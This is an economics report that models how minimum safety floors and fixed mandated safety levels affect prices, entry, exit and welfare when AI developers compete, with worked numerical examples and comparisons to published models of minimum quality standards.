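# Safety floors and mandated safety levels in competitive AI markets

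## What a safety floor is, and how it differs from a fixed level

A safety floor is a legal minimum level of safety that every seller of a product must meet and any seller may exceed. Economists call it a minimum quality standard. Cars and medicines are familiar examples. Ecchia and Lambertini's *Full vs Partial Market Coverage with Minimum Quality Standards* gives the usual reasons for such rules: governments believe that unregulated sellers offer too little quality, and they act either out of paternalism or because people outside the sale bear part of the harm. Researchers have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for example, models regulation as a minimum on the safety investment of the firms that build AI models and the firms that adapt them.

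The effects of a floor are clear only when we compare it with two alternatives. Sellers could face no rule and each pick their own level, or they could face a fixed level that they must all supply exactly.

Suppose a laboratory drops bicycle helmets and records the greatest height from which each still protects the head. With no rule, shops might stock a cheap helmet that protects up to half a metre and an expensive one that protects up to two metres. A floor of one metre would remove only the cheap helmet, while a fixed level of one metre would remove both, because neither protects to exactly one metre.

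Suppose AI models are tested on 1,000 requests for help with serious crimes. One developer (a firm that trains a general-purpose model) sells a model that refuses 990 of them, and a rival's model refuses 800. A floor of 900 forces the rival to improve. This floor is binding because at least one seller would have chosen a lower level without it. A floor of 700 would not bind either developer. A fixed level of 900 also forces the rival to improve, but it bars the first developer from selling its safer model. Few legislators would explicitly forbid extra safety, but a law that prescribes one filter or procedure for everybody can have nearly the same effect, because it leaves sellers little room to differ.

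Without a common rule, leading AI companies have published different capability thresholds for their own models. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found that these thresholds vary so much that outsiders struggle to compare them or to verify whether a model has crossed one, and warned of a possible race to the bottom. The phrase "safety floor" has another meaning in the debate about slowing AI development. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), it means a minimum input to safety research, set as a share of a laboratory's computing power. In this report, it means a minimum level of protection that a product must offer.

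### Safety as a quality that buyers pay for

Petropoulou (2008), in *International Trade, Minimum Quality Standards and the Prisoners' Dilemma*, defines one product as higher quality than another if every buyer would prefer it at the same price. Products that differ in this way are vertically differentiated. A difference in colour doesn't count, because buyers prefer different colours, but a safer model is higher quality as long as it is just as useful.

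Buyers who agree on which product is better can still value the difference differently. In the standard model, which dates back to Mussa and Rosen's *Monopoly and Product Quality*, each buyer has a taste for quality, θ. In its simplest form, a buyer who pays price *p* for a product of quality *q* gets a net benefit of θ*q* − *p*. Suppose one AI model has safety 10 and a price of 30, and another has safety 4 and a price of 6. A buyer with θ = 5 gets 20 from the first and 14 from the second, so buys the safer one. A buyer with θ = 2 would lose 10 on the first and gain 2 on the second, so buys the less safe one.

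In AI markets, many of these buyers are businesses. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that offer their customers a chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay for a model that gives such advice less often. Such an agency is an adapter, a firm that builds a product on a developer's model.

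Sellers can offer different levels because buyers differ, and competition gives them a strong reason to do so. In the model in Shaked and Sutton (1982), *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation*, firms decide first whether to enter a market, then what quality to offer, and last what price to charge. Two firms can both make a profit if their qualities differ, but if they offer the same quality, each undercuts the other until the price reaches cost and neither earns anything.

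Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 10 to 30, with one buyer per unit of income, and a buyer's wellbeing equals a quality score times the money left after the purchase. Going without the product scores 1, the basic version 2 and the better version 3. Production costs nothing. By their formulas, the basic seller then earns about 5.6 and the better one about 92.6. If the better version's score rises to 4, they earn about 11.1 and 138.9. The basic seller's earnings double although its own product has not changed, because the wider quality gap weakens price competition. The basic seller also keeps its quality below its rival's even though raising it would be free.

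A third firm stays out because, with three in the market, competition in quality would push all of them to the top level and prices to zero, so the third could not recover even a tiny entry cost. Shaked and Sutton call their model "very particular". It gives exactly two sellers only when the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, and a wider spread leaves room for more sellers. The incentive to offer different qualities is less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the number of sellers is. Petropoulou also finds this incentive when higher quality costs more per unit, with one seller choosing about twice the quality of the other.

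A binding floor narrows this gap by raising its lower end, which intensifies price competition. Petropoulou reports Ronnen's 1991 finding that a mild floor can raise welfare for this reason. A fixed level eliminates the gap, so two sellers with otherwise identical products can compete only on price.

### Why a market may supply too little safety

A rule can be judged by its effect on consumer surplus or on welfare. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay. Welfare is consumer surplus plus the sellers' profits. Suppose one developer could sell to a clinic, a shop and a student, but must charge them all the same price. Its only possible cost is a one-time payment of 40 for an optional safety programme.

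| | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the clinic | 70 | 100 |
| Worth to the shop | 60 | 80 |
| Worth to the student | 50 | 60 |
| Most profitable price | 50 | 60 |
| Consumer surplus | 20 + 10 + 0 = 30 | 40 + 20 + 0 = 60 |
| Developer's profit | 150 | 180 − 40 = 140 |
| Welfare | 180 | 200 |

The programme would add 60 in value for the buyers and cost 40, so welfare would rise by 20. But the developer cannot raise the price by more than 10 without losing the student, who values the added safety least. Its profit would therefore fall by 10, so it turns the programme down.

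The economist Michael Spence made this argument in general form in 1975. A seller with market power sets quality by what it is worth to the marginal buyer, the one on the edge of not buying, because that buyer limits the price. Welfare depends on what quality is worth to the average buyer, which prices don't reveal. *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?* (Lambertini, 1998) restates the result that, for a given volume of sales, the seller supplies too little quality when the average buyer values an improvement more than the marginal buyer does, and too much when the average buyer values it less. Oversupply would occur if the programme added 10 for the clinic, 20 for the shop and 30 for the student. All three would then value the model at 80, the price would rise from 50 to 80, and the developer would pay up to 90 for safety worth only 60 to the buyers.

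So Spence's argument doesn't justify floors in all cases. It also requires the regulator to find out how much the average buyer values safety, which is difficult. Lambertini adds a case in which a floor has nothing to correct. When tastes are spread evenly and some buyers are priced out, a monopolist offers the same qualities as a planner who maximises welfare, but reduces welfare by selling half as much.

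Two further reasons for undersupply do not depend on the marginal buyer. First, buyers may be unable to tell a safe model from an unsafe one, in which case they will not pay extra for safety. Second, some harm is external, meaning that it falls on people who neither sell nor buy the model, such as the target of a fraud that a chatbot helped to write. If each sale in the example causes external harm of 20 without the programme and 10 with it, welfare net of harm is 120 without the programme and 170 with it. The welfare gain from a floor therefore rises from 20 to 50, while the developer's profits with and without the programme stay the same.

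### What safety costs, and how sellers compete

The safety programme in the table is a fixed cost, because its research, training and testing cost the same however many people use the model. Tsoy also treats safety training as a fixed cost, while running costs and the number of accidents grow with the amount of text a model processes. Petropoulou makes the same distinction between medicines, whose quality comes from research done in advance, and textiles, whose quality comes from better material in every piece.

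Filters that check each query add to the cost of every use. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, put the delay from running such a filter on a graphics chip at tens to hundreds of milliseconds per request. A filter that reasons before it decides takes longer. The one in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) took 0.664 seconds per example, compared with 0.067 for a plain filter on the same chip. Research can reduce the computation required. The filter system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds only 3.5 percent as much computation as the system it replaced, and refuses 0.05 percent of real queries. A developer can therefore spend once on research to lower the cost of every later use, and safety usually involves both one-time and per-use costs.

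The distinction between fixed and per-customer costs matters because a seller passes them on differently. If the cost of the programme in the example rises to 75, paid once, the most profitable price stays at 60 and all three customers buy. If the 75 is instead a cost of 25 per customer, serving three at 60 yields a profit of 105, while serving two at 80 yields 110. The developer therefore raises the price, and the student doesn't buy. A fixed cost is harder on small developers. A developer with a million customers can spread it across them, but a small one may not be able to cover it at all.

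Fixed costs also change what an ideal market would look like. Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026), in *Screening in digital monopolies*, contrast cars, where each better vehicle costs more to make, with software, where copying the best version is practically free. Once the best version exists, welfare is highest when everybody gets it, and its quality should be based on the average buyer's valuation. A monopolist invests less in quality than this ideal, and may also sell a deliberately degraded version to people who would pay little, so that the others keep paying for the full one. A floor can help buyers of the lowest-quality versions in such a product range. Besanko (1988), in *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm*, found that it raises the quality offered to low-paying customers and leaves the top version unchanged.

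How sellers compete matters as much as what safety costs. Under price (Bertrand) competition, sellers set prices and serve all the buyers they attract. Under quantity (Cournot) competition, they commit to volumes and the price adjusts until those volumes sell. Suppose two sellers offer identical products, each unit costs 40 to make, and the price equals 100 minus the total amount on sale. Price competition drives the price to 40 and profits to zero. Under quantity competition, each seller offers 20 units, the price settles at 60, and each earns a profit of 400. Sellers with equal safety can therefore stay in business under quantity competition, and they have less need to differentiate their products.

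Whether AI developers compete on price or on quantity depends partly on how much spare computing capacity they have. A developer with idle machines can cut its price and take on any customer, but one whose data centres are full has in practice committed to a quantity. Petropoulou notes a well-known result that firms which choose capacity first and then prices reach the same outcome as under quantity competition. Tsoy assumes quantity competition, though among the adapters rather than the developers.

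### Privacy in the same frame

Privacy protection fits these definitions with little change. At the same price and usefulness, most people would prefer a chatbot that deletes their conversations to one that keeps them, but a law firm will pay more for this than a teenager asking about football. A privacy floor sets the least protection a seller may offer. Rebuilding a database to meet it is a fixed cost, while the cost of answering customers' deletion requests grows with use. Harm can also be external, as when a model repeats personal details about someone who never used it. Privacy is unusual in that data earn money, so a seller that protects them better may give up advertising income or training material. That loss is a cost of the floor even though it doesn't appear as an expense.

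### Two limits, and the questions for each case

AI safety can't be reduced to one measurable number, though the models treat it that way. A developer can make its AI model less likely to help with cyberattacks while doing nothing about biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues needed different measures just to set thresholds. They used expected harm for cyber and biological misuse, and the observed pace of AI progress for AI models that automate AI research. A floor on one measure can also draw effort away from the risks that measure doesn't cover.

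Catastrophic harm is the more serious limit, because it would fall mostly on people who are not buyers and whose losses therefore don't affect anyone's willingness to pay. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, and the paper's main welfare measure omits even the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. In the example of the clinic, the shop and the student, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing 1,000,000 would add an expected loss of 1,000, five times the largest welfare figure in the table. A result that a floor lowers welfare in such a model therefore applies only to ordinary accidents and ordinary customers.

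Within those limits, comparing a floor or a fixed level with no rule means asking which sellers invest more or less in safety, which enter or leave the market, what happens to prices, and who ends up better off. A seller already above the floor may invest more to restore its lead, or may relax. Every seller has an exit threshold, the highest floor at which it can still cover its costs. If the programme in the example cost 200 and the law required it, the developer could earn at most 180 and would withdraw, and the buyers would lose their surplus of 30. Prices could rise because safety costs money, or fall because a narrower safety gap between sellers makes competition fiercer. The groups that could gain or lose are the sellers, the buyers who wanted safety anyway, the buyers who wanted a cheap model, and the people outside the market whom the model can harm.

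## A floor when two developers compete on price

The economic case for a safety floor rests largely on a model of two sellers that compete on price and pay for quality once, in advance. Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, showed that a well-chosen floor in such a market leaves every buyer better off and raises welfare, even if the product harms nobody outside the market. The seller already above the floor also raises its quality, though the floor does not require it to.

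*Minimum Quality Standards and Equilibrium Selection with Asymmetric Firms* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2005) and *Quality Choice, Fixed Costs and Equilibrium in Models of Vertical Differentiation* (Alvisi, 2000) analyse versions of this model simple enough to solve with numbers. The formulas below come from these papers, but the figures for particular floors are this report's own calculations.

### How the two developers set prices

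As in Shaked and Sutton's model, two developers first choose how safe to make their AI systems. Each sees the other's choice, and then both set prices.

Each customer buys one model or none. A buyer's net benefit is again their taste for safety, *t*, times the model's safety, *s*, minus the price. Tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A developer pays *s*²/2 once to reach safety *s*, and serving customers costs nothing. A small improvement from *s* costs about *s* per unit of safety gained, so equal improvements cost more as safety rises.

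The leader is the safer developer, with safety *H* and price *P*. The weaker seller is the other developer, with safety *L* and price *p*. A customer who is indifferent between the two models has a taste of (*P* − *p*)/(*H* − *L*), because the extra safety is then worth exactly the extra price. A customer who is indifferent between buying the weaker seller's model and buying nothing has a taste of *p*/*L*. The leader sells to everyone whose taste is above the first value, and the weaker seller sells to everyone whose taste is between the two values.

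Each developer then looks for the price that earns the most, given the other's price. For the leader this is *P* = (*p* + *H* − *L*)/2, and for the weaker seller it is *p* = *PL*/(2*H*). Only one pair of prices satisfies both equations:

*P* = 2*H*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)

*p* = *L*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)

Both developers' prices fall as the gap *H* − *L* shrinks, and they reach zero when the gap does. This is the difficulty with a fixed level in this market. At these prices the leader sells to a share 2*H*/(4*H* − *L*) of all potential customers, and the weaker developer always sells to half as many.

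### Safety without a rule

Multiplying price by sales gives revenue of 4*H*²(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)² for the leader and *HL*(*H* − *L*)/(4*H* − *L*)² for the weaker seller. Each developer raises its safety until a further small improvement would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. The levels that satisfy this condition for both developers are *H* = 0.253 and *L* = 0.048.

Price competition would lead the weaker seller to choose a lower safety level than the leader even if safety were free. Lutz (2005), in *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation*, shows that the weaker seller's revenue peaks at four sevenths of the leader's level, or 0.145 here. Because safety costs money, the weaker seller chooses only 0.048, about a fifth of the leader's level.

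The leader charges 0.108 and the weaker seller charges 0.010. About 52 percent of potential customers buy the leader's model, 26 percent buy the weaker seller's, and 21 percent buy nothing. The leader earns sixteen times as much as the weaker seller. Consumer surplus is 0.0432 and welfare is 0.0692.

### What a floor of 0.06 sets off

Suppose the law now requires safety of at least 0.06. The weaker seller must raise its safety from 0.048, while the leader already offers four times the required level.

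If the leader did nothing, the gap between the models would shrink from 0.205 to 0.193. More customers would then see the cheaper model as a reasonable substitute, and the leader would have to cut its price from 0.108 to 0.103 to keep them.

But the leader now gains by improving its own safety. Before the floor, a small improvement at the top brought in 0.2533 per unit of safety gained, exactly its cost. With the rival at 0.06, the same improvement brings in 0.2553 and still costs 0.2533, because moving away from the rival eases the pressure on prices, and this matters more when the rival is close. The leader therefore invests until the rising cost of improvement equals the extra revenue, at 0.2552.

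So the weaker seller has raised its safety by 0.012 and the leader by 0.002. The leader regains only about a sixth of the lead it lost, because improvements cost about four times as much at its level as at 0.06. The gap is narrower than before, and the price of the safer model falls to 0.104 even though the model is slightly safer.

The leader does respond in the model, but its incentive is weak. Staying at 0.2533 would have lowered its profit by less than 0.01%. A modest cost of changing plans, such as repeating a training run, could cancel the improvement. Buyers would still gain, mostly because the cheap model is better and the safe one has a lower price.

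A floor of 0.09 has the same effects on a larger scale. The last column of the table shows the market after a floor has driven the weaker seller out. Entries are rounded, so the surplus and profits in a column may add up to slightly more or less than the total.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.06 | Floor of 0.09 | One seller left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.253 | 0.255 | 0.262 | 0.250 |
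| Weaker seller's safety | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.090 | – |
| Leader's price | 0.108 | 0.104 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| Weaker seller's price | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 | – |
| Share of customers who buy | 79% | 80% | 82% | 50% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.0432 | 0.0466 | 0.0560 | 0.0313 |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0225 | 0.0171 | 0.0313 |
| Weaker seller's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0014 | 0.0004 | – |
| Welfare | 0.0692 | 0.0706 | 0.0736 | 0.0625 |

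### Who gains and who pays

Buyers gain whatever their taste for safety. With the floor at 0.09, the customer who cares most about safety gets a net benefit of 0.168 instead of 0.146, because the leader's model is better and cheaper than without the floor. For a customer with a taste of 0.3, who buys the cheaper model in either case, the net benefit rises from 0.004 to 0.011. A customer with a taste of 0.2, who bought nothing before, starts buying. Some customers in the middle switch from the weaker seller to the leader.

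The cheaper model's price does rise, from 0.010 to 0.016, so Ronnen compares quality-adjusted prices. The cheaper model's price per unit of safety falls from 0.21 to 0.18, and the leader's from 0.43 to 0.36. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (1998), in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, also find that a floor raises the quality of both products, increases sales and reduces the industry's total profit.

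The leader bears most of the sellers' loss under the floor of 0.06. Its profit falls by 0.0019, while the weaker seller loses 0.0001 and buyers gain 0.0034. Bonroy and Constantatos credit Ronnen with the general result that the leader's profit falls steadily as the floor rises, as long as both sellers remain.

As the floor rises, the weaker seller's profit first rises and then falls. *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition* (Pezzino, 2006) explains that the weaker seller can gain because the floor commits it to a higher quality. The leader knows that its rival cannot go back down, so it raises its own quality further, and both benefit from the wider gap. In this example, though, the best floor for the weaker seller is about 0.0484, barely above its own choice of 0.0482, and adds only about a thousandth of one percent to its profit. By 0.0486 the weaker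 seller is already worse off than with no rule. A small developer that supports a floor in such a market must have another reason, such as its customers' doubts about safety.

Even the best floor misses much of the possible gain. Welfare reaches about 0.074 just before the weaker seller leaves the market. Alvisi calculates what a regulator could achieve by setting both safety levels directly, while leaving prices to competition and ensuring that neither seller runs at a loss. The regulator would choose 0.379 for the leader and 0.104 for the weaker seller, and welfare would be 0.081. A floor can bring the weaker seller to roughly 0.104, but it raises the leader only to 0.264. A rule that binds only the weaker seller is therefore a poor way to make the leading model much safer.

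### The exit threshold

As the floor rises, the weaker seller spends more on safety, and the gap between its safety level and the leader's protects it less from price competition. Its profit reaches zero at a floor of about 0.096, which is twice the level it would choose without a floor and a little over a third of the leader's. Above this exit threshold, it leaves the market.

The leader is then a monopolist and chooses safety of 0.25, slightly less than when it had a rival to differentiate itself from. It charges 0.125 and sells to half of the potential customers. Consumer surplus falls from 0.058 just below the threshold to 0.031 just above it. Welfare falls to 0.0625, less than with no floor. The remaining seller exceeds the floor by a wide margin, but the floor still keeps competitors out.

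A floor that the rival can survive reduces the leader's profit, but one that the rival cannot survive raises the leader's profit to 0.031, 28 percent more than with no rule. A leader that knew these numbers would oppose a floor of 0.09 and support one of 0.10. Its support for a strict floor is therefore weak evidence that the floor is good for buyers.

Welfare rises with the floor until the weaker seller exits, and then drops, so the best floor is just below the level that causes exit. Suppose a regulator is sure that the weaker seller can survive a floor of 0.06 but unsure about 0.09. The stricter floor raises welfare by 0.003 if the seller stays and lowers it by 0.008 if the seller leaves, so it is the better choice only if the chance of exit is below about 27 percent. A regulator that doesn't know the weaker seller's costs should therefore set the floor well below the level that would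 be best if it knew them.

Costs other than safety lower the floor at which the weaker seller leaves the market. So far, a developer with no safety has had no costs. If being in the market instead costs each developer 0.001, whatever its safety, the weaker seller leaves at a floor of about 0.077, and the floor of 0.09, which raised welfare in the table, produces a monopoly. Boccard and Wauthy (2004), in *Regulating Quality by Regulating Quantity*, find the same pattern in a model where a newcomer faces an established seller that already offers the highest possible quality. In their model, higher entry costs lower the strictest floor at which the newcomer will still enter, and welfare drops from 0.46 to 0.38 if it stays out. They conclude that a cap on the established seller's sales would usually work better than a floor, because it protects the newcomer from price competition and so makes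 investment in quality worthwhile.

### Which developer leaves

The calculation uses the same costs for both developers, so it cannot predict which will be the leader. When their costs differ, a floor can change which one leads.

Lutz works out a case in which the leader's safety costs are 50 percent higher than its rival's, perhaps because it held the top position before the rival arrived. In the units used here, the leader starts at a safety level of 0.171 and the rival at 0.043. A floor of 0.0855, half the leader's level, requires nothing new of the leader. But the rival can no longer break even at the bottom of the market, so it moves to the top, at 0.25, where its lower costs keep the former leader from displacing it. The former leader cannot make a profit above or below that level, so it leaves the market.

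With a smaller difference in costs, both firms may survive. Bonroy and Constantatos look at differences of up to 9 percent. Either firm could then lead the market, and they assume that the firms settle on the arrangement that would lose them more money if they misjudged it. Without a floor, the more efficient firm leads. A floor just high enough that the less efficient firm could not survive at the bottom of the market makes that firm the leader instead, with the more efficient firm below it. The firms still compete, but consumer surplus is lower than under a slightly milder floor. Bonroy and Constantatos are interested in governments that favour a domestic firm over a foreign one, and they point out that such a floor is hard to recognise as protectionism because it applies equally to everyone.

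Both results depend on the firms being able to swap positions. A developer that has specialised in cheap models may not have the staff or research to build the safest one, in which case it would leave the market.

### People outside the market

None of the welfare figures so far include external harm. Ronnen argues that the case for floors is stronger when high-quality products also benefit people other than the buyer, and gives safety products as the example. This argument needs care because a floor also increases the number of people who use the product, which could increase external harm.

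Suppose each use of a model harms outsiders by 0.1 × (1 − *s*), so that a model with no safety does harm of 0.1 and a perfectly safe one does none. A floor of 0.09 then raises total external harm from 0.0642 to 0.0652, because sales grow enough to outweigh the improvement in each model's safety. Welfare net of harm still rises, from 0.005 to 0.008, because buyers gain. If the same increase in safety removed a larger share of the harm, total harm would fall as well. For example, with harm of 0.1 × (0.5 − *s*) per use, it would fall from 0.0248 to 0.0242.

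Counting external harm also changes the effect of exit on welfare. In the first of these two cases, under the floor of 0.09, each use of the weaker seller's model does 0.091 of harm to outsiders and is worth at most 0.041 to the customer, so society would be better off without that model. When only the leader remains, external harm falls to 0.0375 and net welfare rises to 0.025, three times its level under the floor of 0.09. Buyers lose heavily, but fewer people use a dangerous product. Whether a regulator should worry about the exit threshold therefore depends on whether the cheapest AI models do more harm to others than good to their users, which cannot be determined from the economic model.

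### How far frontier AI developers fit the model

The model suits the largest AI developers well. It treats safety spending as a fixed cost, as much of theirs is, including training and testing. It also has developers choose their safety levels first and then compete on price. That order is reasonable because developers publish the prices businesses pay to use their AI models and can change a price in a day, whereas training a safer AI model takes much longer.

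The treatment of costs also fits frontier developers less well, because they spend heavily on computing power and staff before doing any safety work and must recover that money too. The example with an entry cost of 0.001 suggests that a developer with large debts from training and thin margins may be close to its exit threshold even if meeting the safety floor costs little. Comparing safety budgets with the cost of complying would not show this.

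The model also assumes that the leader can always increase safety at a rising cost. If the leader has already reached the limit of the best known methods, it cannot raise its safety further, and the floor changes only the weaker seller's safety. Alvisi notes that the leader also does not respond in models where quality is free and a technical maximum fixes the top level. Buyers still gain from the floor in that case, but safety at the frontier does not improve.

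Alvisi finds that, without a floor, some customers go without the product only if the keenest buyer values quality nearly five times as much as the least keen. If tastes are closer together, everyone already buys, so a floor cannot bring in new customers. Price may keep few people away from chatbots with free versions, in which case part of the benefit in the table would disappear.

The model assumes that customers know exactly how safe each product is and that the regulator can measure safety at no cost. Buehler and Schuett drop the first assumption in *Certification and minimum quality standards when some consumers are uninformed* and find that a floor still sharpens competition and may deter entry. Boccard and Wauthy object to the second because every floor needs someone to certify compliance, and certifiers have their own interests. The model also assumes that each developer sells one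 product. Most sell several at different prices and could meet a floor by withdrawing the cheapest.

The result can reverse when the number of sellers or the form of competition changes. When sellers compete on quantity, a mild floor lowers welfare in both the two-seller market in Valletti (2000), *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, and the three-seller market that Pezzino studies.

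Two more objections concern time. Boccard and Wauthy cite 1998 work by Maxwell, which finds that floors reduce welfare in the long run because they weaken the incentive to innovate. This could happen because the prospect of a leader's profit funds research, and in the table a floor of 0.09 cuts that profit by 30 percent. The second objection is that the leader may act before the regulator does. When Lutz and colleagues let the leader commit to a level of quality first, the regulator sets a weaker floor and welfare falls. An AI developer could make such a commitment by building its next model and its data centres around a particular level of safety while legislators are still debating what to require.

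## One mandated safety level for every developer

The two developers in the last section profit from the gap between their safety levels, and requiring the same level from both removes that gap. Suppose a law requires both to supply safety of exactly *s*. The market is otherwise the same, so reaching that level has a one-time cost of *s*²/2.

### Why only one developer enters

If both developers build the required model, their products are identical, so the price falls to the running cost, which is zero here, and neither recovers any of the *s*²/2 it spent building the model. At a level of 0.25, each would lose 0.031, more than the leader earned with no rule.

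A developer that expects a rival will therefore stay out. *A Dynamic Model of Bertrand Competition with Entry* (Elberfeld and Wolfstetter, 1996) studies identical firms that pay an entry cost they cannot get back and then compete on price. If each firm correctly predicts what the others will do, exactly one enters and charges the monopoly price. The paper also cites Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988), who showed that when firms decide in turn, the first becomes a monopolist and the threat of later entry does not restrain it.

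Firms that decide simultaneously whether to enter a market can misjudge each other. Under Elberfeld and Wolfstetter's formula, each of two developers facing a fixed level of 0.06 enters with a probability of 88 percent, so there is a 77 percent chance that both enter and lose money. At a level of 0.375, entry costs three quarters of what a monopolist would take in, so each developer enters with a probability of only 25 percent, and the chance that nobody offers a model is 56 percent. With a third potential entrant, each developer is less likely to enter, and that chance rises to 65 percent.

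These mistakes matter less if firms that stayed out can enter later. In one of Elberfeld and Wolfstetter's examples, increasing the number of potential entrants from two to five lowers welfare by 24 percent when firms decide only once, but by about 2 percent when they can reconsider repeatedly and value next period's profit at 90 percent of this period's.

### What the remaining developer supplies

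Suppose the developers avoid such mistakes and one of them enters. It earns the most by charging *s*/2. Half of the potential customers buy at that price, so its revenue is *s*/4. Its buyers' average taste is 3/4, so the model is worth 3*s*/4 to them on average, which is *s*/4 more than they pay. They make up half of the market, so consumer surplus is *s*/8. Welfare is consumer surplus plus revenue minus the cost of safety, or 3*s*/8 − *s*²/2.

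Welfare is highest at *s* = 0.375. A monopolist free to choose would stop at 0.25, because it collects only part of what extra safety is worth to buyers.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.06 | Floor of 0.09 | Fixed at 0.06 | Fixed at 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on sale | 0.253 and 0.048 | 0.255 and 0.060 | 0.262 and 0.090 | 0.060 | 0.375 |
| Prices | 0.108 and 0.010 | 0.104 and 0.012 | 0.094 and 0.016 | 0.030 | 0.188 |
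| Share of customers who buy | 79% | 80% | 82% | 50% | 50% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.0432 | 0.0466 | 0.0560 | 0.0075 | 0.0469 |
| Developers' profits | 0.0260 | 0.0240 | 0.0175 | 0.0132 | 0.0234 |
| Welfare | 0.0692 | 0.0706 | 0.0736 | 0.0207 | 0.0703 |

A safety floor of 0.06 raises welfare slightly, while a fixed level of 0.06 cuts it by 70 percent. The fixed level forbids the safer model, which two thirds of buyers had chosen, and leaves a monopolist selling a poor model.

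The best fixed level does slightly better than no rule, but the regulator has little room for error. Only levels between about 0.33 and 0.42 beat no rule, and even the best of them yields less welfare than the floor of 0.06. If the developers decide on entry at the same moment, no fixed level raises expected welfare above 0.048. (The figure for no rule assumes that the developers don't make similar mistakes about which of them will lead.)

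At a mandated level of 0.375, buyers with a taste for safety above about 0.66 are better off than with no rule, because the model is much safer. The other buyers are worse off, and many of them stop buying.

A floor of 0.375 would have the same result as a fixed level of 0.375. No second developer could afford to enter, and the first would supply exactly 0.375 because it would supply less if allowed. The choice between the two rules therefore matters most at mild levels, where two developers can survive under a floor but not under a fixed level. Leaving aside harm to outsiders, a floor in this market never does worse than a fixed level of the same value.

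### When both developers have already paid

The result changes if developers pay for safety before the level is mandated. Suppose both have paid for a safety level of 0.25, and legislators then require exactly that level. Leaving the market would not recover the cost, so both stay and the price falls to zero. Everyone uses a model, and consumer surplus is 0.125, almost three times what it is with no rule.

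If the fixed safety level is too low, users are worse off than with no rule, even if models are free. At a level of 0.06, which would require the leader to downgrade its model, consumer surplus would be 0.030, compared with 0.043 with no rule. Users gain only if the level is above about 0.086.

Developers must pay again to build the next generation of models, and by then both know what happens to the price. If one of them invests and supplies 0.25, consumer surplus falls to 0.031, below its level with no rule. The losses would then cancel users' initial gain in about seven generations, or in two if neither developer invests. A fixed level can therefore look successful for some time before the effects of lost investment become visible.

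Ecchia, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *Minimum Quality Standards in Hedonic Markets with Environmental Externalities*, also treat the cost of quality as already spent. They find that if the product does little harm to outsiders, the best standard is the highest quality technically possible, which removes all differentiation and reproduces perfect competition. They assume past costs were small enough for both firms to remain profitable, but this cannot hold once competition brings the price to zero. Their result is therefore little evidence of whether firms would invest again.

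### Harm to people outside the market

Suppose each use of a model harms outsiders by *k* − *s*, where *k* is the harm done by a model with no safety. With no rule, total harm is

0.525(*k* − 0.253) + 0.262(*k* − 0.048) = 0.787*k* − 0.146.

The floor of 0.06 makes both models safer, but it also raises sales:

0.531(*k* − 0.255) + 0.266(*k* − 0.060) = 0.797*k* − 0.152.

Before rounding, the difference is 0.0093*k* − 0.0059, so total harm falls only if *k* is below about 0.63. At that value, the leader's safety removes about 40 percent of the harm an unprotected model would do. If it removes less, the extra use adds more harm than the extra safety prevents. Multiplying all harm by the same number doesn't change the threshold. For the floor of 0.09, the threshold is about 0.68.

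*Pollution Linked to Consumption* (Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero, 1996) analyses the same duopoly with cleaner and dirtier products. For a standard just above the dirtier firm's own choice, they print a threshold of about 38. This appears to be an arithmetic slip, because their model gives 0.611, the figure they report for a tax on the dirtier product. They also note that the cleaner firm can do more total damage because it sells twice as much. Here, it does more damage when *k* is above 0.46. In their later version, *Environmental Policy in a Green Market* (2002), a standard raises total emissions and may lower welfare.

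A strict fixed level avoids this problem by making the model expensive. At a level of 0.375, only half of the potential customers buy, and total harm is lower than with no rule, whatever the value of *k*. When *k* is 1, total harm falls from 0.64 to 0.31, mostly because fewer people use a model.

If each use causes harm of *k* − *s*, the regulator should set the level above 0.375. Extra safety now benefits outsiders as well as buyers, and it would be worth its cost up to a level of 0.875. But the developer breaks even only up to 0.5, so that is the strictest level that keeps a model on sale. Welfare net of harm is then 0.3125 − *k*/2. If *k* is above 0.625, welfare is negative and having no model would be better.

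Limits on use work best when safety removes only a small share of the harm. If a cap kept each developer's sales where they were before the floor of 0.06, total harm would fall for any value of *k*. Taxes are less predictable. In Moraga-González and Padrón-Fumero's model, an equal percentage tax on both products increases harm, because both firms cut quality and sales do not change. A slightly higher tax on the dirtier product alone reduces sales of both, and total harm falls when *k* is above 0.611. A subsidy for the cost of cleaner technology always reduces harm, because it improves both products without increasing sales.

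### Arguments for a fixed level

One argument for a fixed level is that it is easy to enforce. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that crude rules, such as bans on Sunday trading, can be better than taxes when violations are easier to detect. An inspector could similarly check whether every developer runs the same prescribed filter. But this argument supports simple rules more than it supports fixed levels. Checking that a model refuses at least 900 out of 1,000 test requests takes the same work whether or not the law also forbids a score of 990, and enforcing that upper limit takes extra work.

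Compatibility is a better reason to require every developer to do the same thing. If all developers label AI-generated images in one format, other software can read every label. A developer that switches alone to a better format makes its labels useless to that software. This is a reason to require a single format, but the law could still let developers exceed the required level of protection.

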